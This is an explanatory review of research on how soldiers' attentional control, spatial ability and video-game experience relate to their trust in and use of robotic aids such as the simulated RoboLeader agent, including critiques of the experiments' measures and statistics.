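# Individual differences in soldiers' trust of robotic teammates

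## What is well-calibrated trust in a robot, and how are differences between people measured?

Soldiers' trust in robots is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Armies use ground robots and drones to scout roads, look for explosives and watch for attackers. Some run software that can plan a route or suggest a change of plan. The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) assumes that a human stays in charge. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes the software as subordinate to its supervisor, much as a soldier is to a commander. The supervisor therefore has to decide many times in a mission whether to take the machine's advice.

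Two soldiers with the same robot may make very different decisions. Since the 2000s, ARL and groups working with it have studied whether lasting differences between people explain this. They have looked at attention, spatial skill, video-game experience, general readiness to trust machines, and the belief that automation is perfect. Many participants were students or local civilians rather than soldiers, and many of the experiments measured how well people performed without asking whether they trusted the robot. It therefore matters how each experimenter defined trust and what they measured.

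### Trust and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation where they could be let down. An operator does not need to trust a scouting robot if she can see the whole road herself or if she loses nothing when the robot is wrong.

Other researchers had used "trust" to mean a belief, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this framework, trust is an attitude and using the machine is a behaviour. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of switching the automation on also affect what a person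 intends to do, and a shortage of time can prevent them from acting on that intention. An operator may trust a route planner but be too rushed to set it up, or doubt it but follow it anyway because they are busy with other tasks.

A person's trust in a robot is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is. Overtrust is more trust than the robot's reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. They illustrate both with examples from outside the military. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

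The right level of trust depends on the robot's reliability, so more trust is not always better. A rating of six out of seven suits a robot that is nearly always right but is too high for one that is right only half the time. Calibration is hard to measure because a seven-point attitude scale and a percentage of correct recommendations have no common unit. An experimenter can show that trust rises and falls with reliability, but cannot tell whether a rating of six is one point too high.

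Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the robot's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Someone whose trust has high specificity might rely on a robot's map-reading in daylight but check it at night.

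### Compliance and reliance

Lee and See mostly use "reliance" for any use of automation. Research on alarms needs a finer distinction, because an operator can infer something from an alarm's silence as well as from its sound. Compliance means acting on a robot's alert or recommendation. Reliance, in the narrower sense, means leaving the robot unchecked while it is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler make the same distinction in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, where compliance is the tendency to perform the action that an alert cues and reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting as long as no alert comes. Their experiment tested how independent the two are in practice.

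Scores on a trust questionnaire are likely to differ somewhat from how operators behave with a robot, because robots can err in two ways. A robot prone to false alarms errs mostly by alerting needlessly, so an operator has reason to doubt its alerts. A robot prone to misses errs mostly by failing to alert, so an operator has reason to keep looking while it is quiet. A sensible operator would treat the two robots differently even if they made the same number of mistakes, but might still give both the same trust score.

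### Three operators and one robot

A trust rating leaves out a lot, as an invented example shows. A robot scouts ahead of a convoy and recommends a change of route 18 times. Twelve recommendations are right and six are wrong, so the robot is right two-thirds of the time. Adams accepts all 18. Brown rejects half of them at random. Clark accepts 11 of the right ones and one of the wrong ones.

| Operator | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
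|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Brown (on average) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Clark | 11 of 12 (92%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |

The first column of figures gives each operator's rate of correct acceptance, and the next gives the rate of correct rejection. Neither is enough alone, since Adams has a perfect score on one and zero on the other. The share of right recommendations an operator accepts, minus the share of wrong ones accepted, measures how well that operator tells good advice from bad. The difference is zero for Adams (100 minus 100), zero for Brown (50 minus 50) and 75 percentage points for Clark (92 minus 17). Adams accepts the robot's recommendations twice as often as Brown, but neither of them distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones.

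Suppose that all three fill in a questionnaire afterwards and each rates their trust at five out of seven. Adams picks five because most of the routes turned out well. Brown rather likes the robot but was too busy to read its messages. Clark has noticed that it is right about two times in three. Nobody could reconstruct the table from these ratings. A rating is a single number for trust in the robot overall, whereas the quality of the decisions depends on two rates, which depend on what the operator did in each case. Clark's advantage is the specificity of her trust, and its overall level may be the same as anyone else's.

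Accepting every recommendation does not necessarily mean that Adams overtrusts the robot. If Adams knows that the robot is right two times in three and cannot check any single recommendation, accepting everything is the best policy when both kinds of error are equally serious. It yields 12 correct decisions. An operator who tried to match the robot's reliability by accepting 12 recommendations at random would, on average, accept eight right ones and reject two wrong ones, making ten correct decisions. Lee and See similarly allow that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be bad.

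The best choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accepting everything produces six wrong acceptances, and rejecting everything produces twelve wrong rejections. If a wrong acceptance (driving into an ambush, say) is more than twice as harmful as a wrong rejection, an operator who cannot check does better to ignore the robot. Whether someone's behaviour counts as overtrust therefore depends on what they could have checked and how much harm a mistake would have done.

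All of this concerns compliance. To measure reliance, an experimenter would also need periods when the robot stays silent, including some when it has missed a danger, and would need to record whether the operator looked for danger during them.

### RoboLeader and its missions

Much of ARL's evidence comes from one simulated system, RoboLeader. This software agent coordinates a team of robots and recommends route changes to one human operator, who deals with the agent instead of with each robot in turn. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version, which responds to a blocked or hostile area on a robot's route, a new high-priority place to search, or a disabled vehicle.

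When a hostile area lies across a route, the program picks a safe point on either side of it and computes a path tightly around the area. It builds this path one intersection at a time, always choosing the neighbouring intersection closest in a straight line to the end point. It then joins the new segment to the old route, so the robot still covers as much of its planned search as possible. For a high-priority area, it computes one segment to the area and another from there to the original destination. The operator can then approve or modify the finished route.

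In the 2010 experiment, thirty people from the Orlando area each ran two missions of about half an hour, one with four robots and one with eight. Half of them had RoboLeader. They all had to find ten insurgents and ten improvised bombs in the robots' video feeds, with no automatic help in recognising targets. Six events in each mission required a new route. Participants without RoboLeader had to notice the event and redraw the route themselves, while the others received a proposed route. Five times per mission, the screen went blank and a question appeared, such as which areas the robots had already searched. These questions measure situation awareness, or how well someone perceives what is happening, understands it and anticipates what comes next.

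Later experiments changed the setting but kept the same basic workload. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, put the operator in a manned vehicle, in a convoy with a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. Each participant ran one mission by hand, one in which RoboLeader kept the vehicles properly spaced, and one in which it also proposed route changes. Meanwhile, they watched 360-degree camera views around their vehicle and clicked on armed civilians and armed vehicles, with unarmed civilians and friendly soldiers as distractors. In another convoy experiment, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, participants also had to communicate with their command. In a typical mission, participants thus supervise the robots' routes, spot targets, and answer messages or questions at the same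 time.

Experimenters control RoboLeader's errors, which makes it useful for studying calibration. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, the agent helped to manage four ground robots and was prone to either false alarms or misses, with a reliability of 60% or 90%. RoboLeader is less useful for studying vulnerability, the other part of Lee and See's definition, because participants in the 2010 and 2013 experiments earned $15 an hour and no one was harmed if a simulated convoy took the wrong road.

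### Reported trust, use of advice and task success

Experimenters can measure three things in such a mission: the trust a person reports, what the person does with the robot's advice, and how well the whole task goes. Papers on trust often don't keep them separate.

Wright and colleagues measured reported trust with a 22-question survey on usability and trust, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. They adapted the trust questions from a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Participants completed the survey once, after all three missions. A single score at the end of a session cannot show whether trust rose and fell with the robot's performance, so it cannot measure specificity.

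Behaviour gives a moment-by-moment record, and Barnes and colleagues accept it as a second way to measure trust, through misuse (depending on an unreliable system) and disuse (neglecting a reliable one). But behaviour is hard to interpret. An operator who accepts a bad route may have trusted the agent too much to check, or may have checked and misread the map. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* therefore examined eye movements to distinguish complacency from mistakes in processing the information.

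Task success is the least direct measure of trust. In their 2010 experiment, Chen and colleagues counted targets found, scored answers to situation-awareness questions and asked participants to rate their workload, but they did not include a trust questionnaire. Their results show that different measures can support different conclusions. Participants with RoboLeader finished a mission in 20.7 minutes on average, compared with 23.8 minutes without it. They also clicked less often on the small video images that they had to enlarge to identify targets, which Chen and colleagues call complacency. The clicks are weak evidence that these participants trusted RoboLeader too much, partly because a shorter mission leaves less time for clicking. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of targets they found, so the target counts give no sign that too much trust harmed performance.

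### Measuring the five traits

An operator's behaviour depends on the robot, the task and the operator's own characteristics. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) similarly divides the determinants of how people respond to warnings into normative, task and operator factors. The five traits are operator factors. In the ARL experiments of 2010 and 2013, participants completed the trait measures before any training on RoboLeader, so experience with the agent could not affect their answers.

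Spatial ability is the only one of the five that these researchers measure as an ability, using timed tests with right and wrong answers. The Cube Comparison Test measures spatial visualisation, the ability to rotate objects mentally. Participants have three minutes to decide whether each of 21 pairs of six-sided cubes could show the same cube rotated. Wright and colleagues scored it as correct answers minus incorrect ones. The Spatial Orientation Test measures the ability to reorient oneself in space, using 32 computerised questions modelled on a test of compass directions. The score is the average response time divided by the number of correct answers. Someone who averages 10 seconds and gets 25 right scores 0.4, while someone who averages 20 seconds and gets 20 right scores 1.0. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation with this score means a positive correlation with spatial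 orientation ability.

Attentional control is usually measured with a questionnaire, the Attentional Control Survey, which Derryberry and Reed published in 2002. It consists of statements about focusing and shifting attention, such as being distracted by noise during a difficult task or switching quickly from one task to the next. People mark how often each statement is true of them, from "almost never" to "always". Chen and colleagues say the survey has 21 items, though the version they print has 20. Its internal consistency is high, at 0.88 out of a maximum of 1, which means that a person's answers to the different items tend to agree. Those answers could still be wrong, since people may misjudge their own concentration, which is why the term is *perceived* attentional control.

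Gaming experience is also self-reported, but participants report a habit rather than a skill. They choose one of six frequencies, from daily to never, and name the types of game they play most. Wright and colleagues counted daily and weekly players as frequent. They classed games as action games if they mainly test hand–eye coordination and quick reactions under time pressure, such as first-person shooters, racing games and real-time strategy. Thirteen of their thirty participants were frequent players of action games, and the other seventeen formed the comparison group. This grouping would put people who play word puzzles every day in the comparison group along with people who never play games.

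Propensity to trust is a stable, general readiness to trust machines that a person has before any contact with a particular one. The scales for measuring it developed from work on trust between people. Lee and See report that Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale has an internal consistency of 0.76, and that scores taken seven months apart correlate at 0.56. The earlier scores therefore account for less than a third of the variation in the later ones, which is stable enough to count as a trait only in a loose sense. Lee and See also discuss a complacency scale from the early 1990s as a measure of the general tendency to trust automation. It measures complacency potential, which is how inclined a person is to leave automation unmonitored.

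Perfect-automation scales are questionnaires that measure the perfect automation schema, the two-part belief that automation performs almost perfectly and that it either works or is broken.

If people rate their general trust in machines on one questionnaire and their trust in RoboLeader on another, the two ratings may agree partly because some people tend to circle high numbers. A link between a timed cube test and a trust rating does not have this problem, because the cube test does not rely on self-report.

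Researchers also analyze the scores differently. Chen and colleagues combined the two spatial tests into one score and kept it as a number in their analysis. Wright and colleagues kept the tests separate and used a median split, dividing participants into "high" and "low" groups at the middle score. This produced two groups of 15 for attentional control and for spatial orientation, and groups of 13 and 17 for the cube test. A median split is easy to present, but it can put people with nearly equal scores in opposite groups, and it ignores differences within each group. "High" is also relative to the sample, so a participant with high spatial ability in one experiment could have counted as low in another.

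## Does attentional control change how people respond to a robot's errors?

A soldier who supervises a robot usually has other work to do, and checking the robot takes attention away from it. Soldiers who find it hard to switch between tasks might check less often and suffer more when the robot misses something, while those who switch easily might check more and might lose patience with a robot that keeps raising false alarms. ARL researchers used the questionnaire on perceived attentional control to test these ideas, first with a simulated tank and then with RoboLeader.

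### The gunner experiment

In the 2000s, the US Army was planning a combat vehicle with a commander, a driver and a gunner, but no dedicated operator for the platoon's ground robot. A model of the crew's workload suggested that the gunner had the most spare capacity. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students at the University of Central Florida, 20 men and four women aged 18 to 34, act as both gunner and robot operator.

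Each student used one screen to watch the area around the simulated tank, fire at hostile soldiers and report civilians aloud, and another to look for targets through the robot's cameras. The robot drove itself in two of the three missions. In one of these, students only watched its video, while in the other they also had to examine still images and mark targets on a map. In the third mission, they drove the robot with a joystick. Meanwhile, a synthetic voice asked them a question every 33 seconds, such as whether a radio call sign was one of three they were tracking. Each mission lasted about 15 minutes, with ten hostile soldiers and ten civilians along the tank's route.

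A target-recognition aid signalled the direction of hostile soldiers with a vibrating belt and a red dot on the gunnery screen. It never signalled civilians. Half of the students had an aid prone to false alarms, and the other half had one prone to misses. Both versions were right in 12 of 20 cases (60%).

| Aid | Hostile soldiers signalled | Hostile soldiers missed | Needless alerts | Correct silences |
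|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Miss-prone | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did not need to watch the gunnery screen for hostile soldiers until an alert came, although eight of the 18 alerts were false. The miss-prone aid gave no false alerts, but students who used it had to find eight of the ten soldiers without its help. According to *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a later account of the experiment, the students knew the aid was unreliable.

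Chen and Terrence's *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance* (2009) also reports the experiment, and Chen's *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment* (2011) reports it alongside two earlier gunner experiments. In all four publications, the results on unreliable aids come from the same 24 students, so the later publications are not independent evidence.

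### Which errors harmed which group

Chen and Terrence wanted to know whether differences between people could explain a disagreement in earlier research. Some experimenters had found that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, while others had found that false alarms reduce both. Chen and Terrence divided the students into high and low groups by their scores on the Attentional Control Survey and compared how each group performed with each aid.

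The researchers report a significant interaction between attentional control and error type for the number of hostile soldiers found, F(1,16) = 7.36, p < .05. They conclude that the aid's false alarms did more harm to the group with high attentional control, while its misses did more harm to the group with low attentional control.

Only the conclusion about the group with low attentional control is well supported. The table shows the average share of hostile soldiers found over the three missions, calculated from Chen and Terrence's means, weighting each student equally.

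| Perceived attentional control | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 73% (5 students) | 50% (7 students) |
| High | 60% (7 students) | 62% (5 students) |

Participants with low attentional control did much worse with the miss-prone aid. Those with high attentional control did about equally well with either aid, as *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* states, but the 2008 report describes them as doing better with the miss-prone aid.

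The discrepancy probably comes from how the analysis weighted the students. The analysis also accounted for spatial ability, which divided the 24 students into eight cells, two of which held one student each. Such an analysis ordinarily gives each cell equal weight. With equal weights, the high group averages 53% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 70% with the miss-prone aid. But one student, who found 80% to 90% of the soldiers, then counts as much toward the 70% as the other four combined. The low group's result holds with either weighting, at 73% against 50% or 83% against 49%.

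Performance on the other tasks is some evidence that false alarms harmed the high group. In the robot task, the low group found more targets when the gunnery aid was false-alarm-prone and the high group found more when it was miss-prone, F(1,16) = 4.80, p < .05. Answers to the spoken questions showed the same trend, but it was not significant. Chen and Terrence report another significant interaction for civilians near the tank, F(1,16) = 3.60, p < .05, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .08, which is above the usual threshold.

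Spatial ability cannot explain why students with low attentional control struggled with the miss-prone aid. Students with higher spatial ability found more hostile soldiers overall, F(1,16) = 6.31, p < .05. Five of the seven low-attention students with the miss-prone aid had high spatial ability, compared with one of the five with the false-alarm-prone aid. If spatial ability were the cause, the low-attention students should have done better with the miss-prone aid. Spatial ability also correlated with preferring the belt over the red dot (r = 0.51), but that is a preference about how to receive alerts rather than a measure of trust in them.

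### Saving effort or failing to keep up

Chen and Terrence's explanation is that people with low attentional control find multitasking harder and so rely on automation when they have it, whereas people with high control rely on their own ability to multitask.

In the simulated tank, the gunnery and robot displays were on separate monitors, so looking at one meant neglecting the other. The argument is that a student who found switching difficult could save effort by looking for hostile soldiers only when the aid alerted her. This worked well with the false-alarm-prone aid, which signaled every soldier and caused only eight unnecessary looks, but badly with the miss-prone aid, which stayed silent for eight soldiers out of ten. A student who switched easily could look at the gunnery screen whenever she chose, so she would find some of the soldiers that the miss-prone aid missed. She would also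 need alerts less, and might stop acting on them after several false ones.

Psychologists call someone who simplifies a task to save mental effort a "cognitive miser", and the RoboLeader researchers later applied the term to people with low attentional control.

The low group did check the miss-prone aid, though less often or less successfully than the high group. They found five of the ten soldiers on average, but the aid signalled only two. Even if they acted on both alerts, they must themselves have found three of the eight soldiers it missed. On the same assumption, the high group found about four.

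The gap between students with low and high attentional control depended on how hard the robot task was. When the robot drove itself and students only watched its video, the low and high groups found 60% and 62% of hostile soldiers with the miss-prone aid. When students had to drive the robot, the figures were 40% and 64%. The low group's decline between these two missions was significant, F(1,6) = 7.1, p < .05, but the overall difference between the groups was not, F(1,10) = 1.4. Chen and Terrence interpret the decline as growing reliance on the aid, but driving the robot could equally have left these students with too little attention to search properly.

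Chen and Terrence had no record of where the students looked, so they inferred it from the number of civilians the students reported. The aid never signalled civilians, and a student could find them only by watching the gunnery screen. The high group found more civilians with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, while the low group found about the same number with either. This is consistent with the high group watching more closely when the aid was prone to misses. But the result had a p of about .08, and a student can look straight at a screen without noticing a civilian on it.

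The evidence that the high group discounted false alarms is also indirect. The false-alarm-prone aid signalled all ten hostile soldiers, but the high group found only 60% of them, while students with a perfectly reliable aid in one of the earlier gunner experiments found more than 80%. Chen and Terrence conclude that the high group did not comply with the alerts. But each alert indicated only one of eight directions, so some students may have turned in that direction and failed to spot the soldier. A record of what each student did after each alert, true or false, would distinguish these explanations, which a count of soldiers found cannot do.

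Saving effort should bring some benefit, such as better performance on another task or a less tiring mission. The group with low attentional control found fewer targets with the robot when the aid was miss-prone, so any attention they saved on gunnery did not improve their work on the robot task. They may have wanted an easier time, but the results fit at least as well with people who were trying to check and could not keep up.

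### Equal trust ratings

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the aid when asked questions adapted from the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. This is the experiment's only direct measure of trust, and it does not support the idea that the low group overtrusted the aid.

Chen and Terrence nevertheless suggest, based on performance, that the low group trusted the aid more. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* also proposes that ratings may not reflect people's "actual trust", meaning their use of the aid. If trust is defined as use, ratings could not show that two people with equal trust use the aid differently. Lee and See distinguish attitude from behaviour, which allows a simpler account in which both groups held similar opinions of the aid but had different amounts of attention left for checking it.

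Self-confidence may also play a part. Chen and Terrence cite earlier work by Lee and Moray, who found that operators tend to take manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the automation. Two people could give an aid the same rating but use it differently because one is more confident of managing without it. The gunner experiment did not measure self-confidence, so this is only a suggestion.

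A later study of military aviators found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty aviators a set of simulated flying tasks, four of which could be automated. The aviators rated their trust after each trial on a checklist that Jian and colleagues had developed, while the computer logged when they used the automation. Their ratings did not predict their use of it, but they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher. The sample was too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use, and the experiment did not compare people by attentional control. Still, the logged behaviour supports the view that workload can change how people use automation without a matching change in trust.

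### RoboLeader without errors

RoboLeader made no errors in the 2010 experiment, so the experiment cannot test whether attentional control changes how people respond to errors. It does indicate which traits matter when the automation works. With eight robots instead of four, participants found about 62% of targets, down from 76%, and answered only about half as many situation-awareness questions correctly.

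People with higher spatial ability found significantly more targets, F(1,26) = 8.83. Attentional control made no significant difference to target detection, but people who scored higher on it reported lower workload, as did frequent video-game players. Frequent players had better situation awareness than infrequent players only among participants who had RoboLeader, F(1,11) = 5.90.

People with higher spatial ability also clicked more often to enlarge the robots' small video images (r = 0.45). Chen and colleagues had treated infrequent clicking as a sign of complacency. But if clicking also depends on visual search skill, a person who clicks less may be worse at searching without being more trusting.

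### RoboLeader with errors

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) then tested a RoboLeader that made mistakes, in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*. Forty people from the Orlando area took part, 23 men and 17 women with an average age of about 24. The study had four groups of ten, one for each combination of error type and reliability (60% or 90%).

At 60% reliability, the false-alarm-prone version proposed all five route changes that a mission needed and four that it did not. The miss-prone version proposed only two of the ten changes needed. At 90% reliability, the false-alarm-prone version made one needless proposal, and the miss-prone version proposed eight of the ten changes needed. Participants had to make the missing changes themselves. They could recognise a false alarm by checking the map, which showed a red or blue square only for genuine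 events.

Each participant managed four robots in two missions of about half an hour each. They looked for ten armed insurgents among some 600 civilians and, in one mission, 600 friendly soldiers. They also had to reset four gauges whenever a reading went out of range, and answer a recorded question every 30 seconds.

Attentional control was again related to performance when the automation was prone to misses. In the two miss-prone groups, people with lower attentional control changed fewer of the routes that needed changing, F(1,18) = 6.0, p = .04. Most of the difference came from the 60% version, where low scorers changed 60% of these routes and high scorers changed 73%. With the 90% version, both changed 76%. Across all five tasks together, high scorers also did better in the miss-prone groups, F(5,14) = 4.50, p = .012, but not significantly better in the false-alarm-prone ones.

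As in the gunner experiment, the low scorers checked the automation at least some of the time. The miss-prone RoboLeader at 60% reliability handled two events in ten, and low scorers dealt with six, so they must have noticed at least four of the eight events it missed. High scorers noticed at least five. The comparison involves only ten people, so one or two of them could have changed the result considerably.

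The experiment therefore replicated half of the earlier result. Misses again did more harm to people with low attentional control, but this time false alarms did not put people with high attentional control at a disadvantage. The researchers suggest that this was because recommendations were easier to check. All of the tasks were on one monitor, and a glance at the map could confirm a recommendation, whereas the gunner in the earlier experiment had to move between monitors and search the scene.

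This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. At 60% reliability, 44% of alerts were false in both experiments, but the gunner received eight false alarms in 15 minutes, while the RoboLeader participants received four in half an hour. People may tolerate a false alarm every seven or eight minutes but not every two. The RoboLeader participants also knew in advance which kind of error to expect. In the false-alarm-prone groups, participants dealt with at least 95% of the necessary route changes on average, which left almost no room for attentional control to make a difference on that task.

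The RoboLeader study also has a statistical weakness. The researchers compared high and low scorers separately for each type of error, and found a significant difference for misses but not for false alarms. This can happen even when the true effects are similar. They needed to test the difference between the two effects directly, as Chen and Terrence did with the gunners, to show that error type changes the effect of attentional control. The RoboLeader result agrees with the gunner result about misses, but it is weaker evidence of an interaction.

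### Ability, games and trust in the same experiment

The gauge task helps to distinguish trust from a general ability to do several things at once, because RoboLeader did not assist with it, and trust in RoboLeader is not needed to explain why someone is slow to reset a gauge. People with higher attentional control responded to the gauges faster, especially when RoboLeader was less reliable. The published figures for this result do not match. The reported effect size (a partial eta squared of 0.31) corresponds to an F of about 16, not the published 84.7, though an F of 16 would still be highly significant. Chen and colleagues likewise concluded that attentional control mattered most for the secondary tasks, the gauges and the recorded questions.

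The low scorers also did not appear to sacrifice one task to do better at another. With the miss-prone RoboLeader, they performed poorly on all the tasks. Although the researchers had proposed the cognitive-miser explanation, they concluded that this pattern looked more like a limit on attention than a deliberate strategy. Limited attention is also the better explanation for the gunner experiment, where the low group's work with the robot suffered along with their gunnery. The distinction matters in practice because a warning against complacency might help people who are saving effort, but would do little for people who are already checking as much as they can.

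Spatial ability predicted performance on the two tasks that needed the most visual search. People with higher scores found more insurgents, F(1,35) = 4.1, p = .045, and their advantage was larger when the scene was crowded with friendly soldiers. They also changed more routes, F(1,35) = 7.5, p = .008. When RoboLeader was miss-prone and 60% reliable, they handled 74% of the routes, compared with 56% for people with lower scores, a larger gap than the one for attentional control in the same condition. Spatial ability had no significant effect on the five tasks taken together.

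Frequent gamers reset the gauges faster than infrequent gamers, F(1,38) = 8.19, p = .009. Their situation awareness was slightly better, but not significantly (p = .076). The researchers also report that gaming experience had a significant effect on overall performance, F(5,34) = 2.42, p = .04, but that F value gives a p just above .05.

None of these results measures trust, but participants also completed a survey on usability and trust after both missions. Trust scores did not differ significantly between people with high and low attentional control, or between people with the false-alarm-prone and miss-prone versions. Those with the miss-prone version answered more situation-awareness questions correctly, which suggests that they watched the map more closely, but again nobody tracked their eyes.

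In both experiments with unreliable automation, people with low attentional control performed worse when the automation missed things, but they did not report trusting it more.

### Measuring attention without a questionnaire

All of these experiments relied on a questionnaire in which people described their own attention. Derryberry and Reed provided some support for it when they found that people with high scores were better at resisting interference in a test of conflicting spatial signals. But in the gunner experiments before the one with unreliable aids, ARL researchers found that scores were only somewhat weakly related to how well people performed several tasks at once. A person's score may partly reflect general confidence, which could itself affect how readily they overrule a machine. Chen and Terrence recommended that future experiments add tests of how well people actually shift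 their attention.

Researchers have since begun to treat attention control as an ability, not only as something people report about themselves. *Process-based measures in high-stakes testing* examines new measures of attention control among US Navy flight students, but compares them with training results rather than trust. *Paying Attention to Trust* examines attention control because studies of working memory had given mixed results in explaining people's use of automation, and it covers attitudes towards automation as well as performance. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) uses simulated air traffic control to examine whether multitasking ability changes the benefits and drawbacks of supervising imperfect automation.

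The most relevant recent result comes from *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025). Participants chose an uncrewed vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an automated system. The interface provided no, medium or high agent transparency, meaning the extent to which it shows an agent's aims, reasoning and expected results. Greater transparency helped people with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but did not help people with lower attention control.

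Accuracy of use is a closer measure of calibration than a count of targets. The result also fits the idea that checking takes attention, so people with less attention to spare gain little from extra information to check. Effort-saving is also possible, since some participants may have decided that the explanations were not worth reading.

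## Do spatial ability and video-game experience improve trust, or only performance?

In the RoboLeader experiments, people with higher spatial ability found more targets, and frequent gamers tended to have better situation awareness. They may have done better because they were quicker to notice when the robot was wrong, which would help them calibrate their trust. Or they may have been faster at searching video and reading maps, which would improve their performance with or without a robot. People who play more video games also often score higher on spatial tests, so an apparent effect of one trait may come from the other.

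### A convoy at three levels of automation

Wright and colleagues examined both traits in their 2013 convoy experiment with 21 men and nine women, whose average age was 24.7. Each mission contained 30 targets, and the researchers scored participants on those near their route.

| Average result | No RoboLeader | RoboLeader spaces vehicles | RoboLeader also proposes routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
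| Situation-awareness score | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating | 69 | 55 | 47 |

RoboLeader significantly increased the share of targets found and reduced workload. The rise in situation awareness was not significant for the sample as a whole, but it differed between people with high and low spatial orientation, F(2,27) = 4.10, p = .028. Without RoboLeader, the high group answered 84.0% of the situation awareness questions correctly and the low group 57.4%. Each mission had only five questions, so the gap is a little over one question per person.

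According to Wright and colleagues, RoboLeader brought the low group nearly level with the high group. The averages suggest that the gap narrowed partly because the high group got worse. The groups were the same size, so the overall average lies midway between their averages. If the high group had stayed at 84.0% when RoboLeader proposed routes, the overall average of 76.7% would put the low group at 69.4%, still about 15 points behind.

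Target detection followed a similar pattern, F(2,27) = 4.03, p = .030. The low group found more targets with each increase in automation. The high group did best when RoboLeader only spaced the vehicles, and dropped to the low group's level when it also proposed routes. Wright and colleagues suggest that too much automation made skilled people complacent or disengaged.

That would be a form of overtrust, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers did not report how often people accepted RoboLeader's proposals, or whether the high group checked them less before accepting them. Eye tracking also gives some reason for doubt. Averaged across all participants, people spent nearly as much of the mission looking at the map when they only had to judge RoboLeader's route changes (18.3%) as when they had to change routes themselves (19.0%).

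Scores on the cube comparison test had no significant relation to targets found (p = .60) or situation awareness (p = .97). Supervising a convoy may depend less on mentally rotating objects than on working out which way a vehicle on the map is facing. If so, the claim that "spatial ability" helps people supervise robots is too broad, because the relation depends on which spatial skill is tested.

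The 13 frequent action gamers had better situation awareness than the other 17 participants, F(1,28) = 4.52, p = .042. Their advantage appeared in the missions with no help and with the most help, but the interaction with level of automation was not significant (p = .098). The 2010 and 2011 experiments found differences in the same direction, but the evidence in each is weak.

Eye tracking showed that gamers looked more often at the video from the drone and from the unmanned ground vehicle, which drove about 50 metres ahead of the manned vehicle. People with high spatial orientation also looked more often at the ground vehicle's video. But how much people looked at the drone's video did not predict their situation awareness. With fourteen screen areas, four gaze measures and four trait groupings, there were also 224 possible comparisons, of which about 11 would be significant by chance.

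*Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013) reports the same experiment and the same results for gaming and spatial ability, so it does not add a second sample.

### Trust scores and traits

Wright and colleagues found that scores on their usability and trust survey did not correlate with spatial ability, gaming experience or attentional control. The scores also did not correlate with the number of targets found or with workload.

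This experiment provides the most direct evidence on whether spatial ability affects trust in RoboLeader, and it found no sign of an effect. But with 30 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 to be significant, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a modest link. Scores also varied little, which made a link harder to detect. The possible range was 22 to 154, but everyone scored between 108 and 144, with an average of about 125, or 5.7 out of 7 per question. The total combined questions about trust with questions about how easy RoboLeader was to use, so someone who trusted it but disliked the display could have scored the same as someone who distrusted it but liked the display.

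Wright and colleagues did not vary RoboLeader's reliability, so even a clear correlation with trust would not have shown whose trust was better calibrated. If people with high spatial orientation had reported more trust, they might have been recognising good advice or failing to question it.

### How spatial skill could improve calibration

An operator who reads maps and video quickly can check more of a robot's advice in the time available. Suppose a robot proposes 18 route changes, six of them wrong, and two operators each have three minutes to check them. Davis needs 10 seconds per proposal and checks all 18. Evans needs 20 seconds, so checks nine and accepts the other nine unseen. If both judge correctly whenever they check, Davis rejects all six wrong proposals, while Evans on average rejects three and accepts three.

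Suppose two soldiers work with the same robot, and Davis, who has better spatial skill, makes 18 correct decisions while Evans makes 15. They might still give the robot the same trust rating. In that case, spatial skill would have improved the use of the robot's advice without changing trust.

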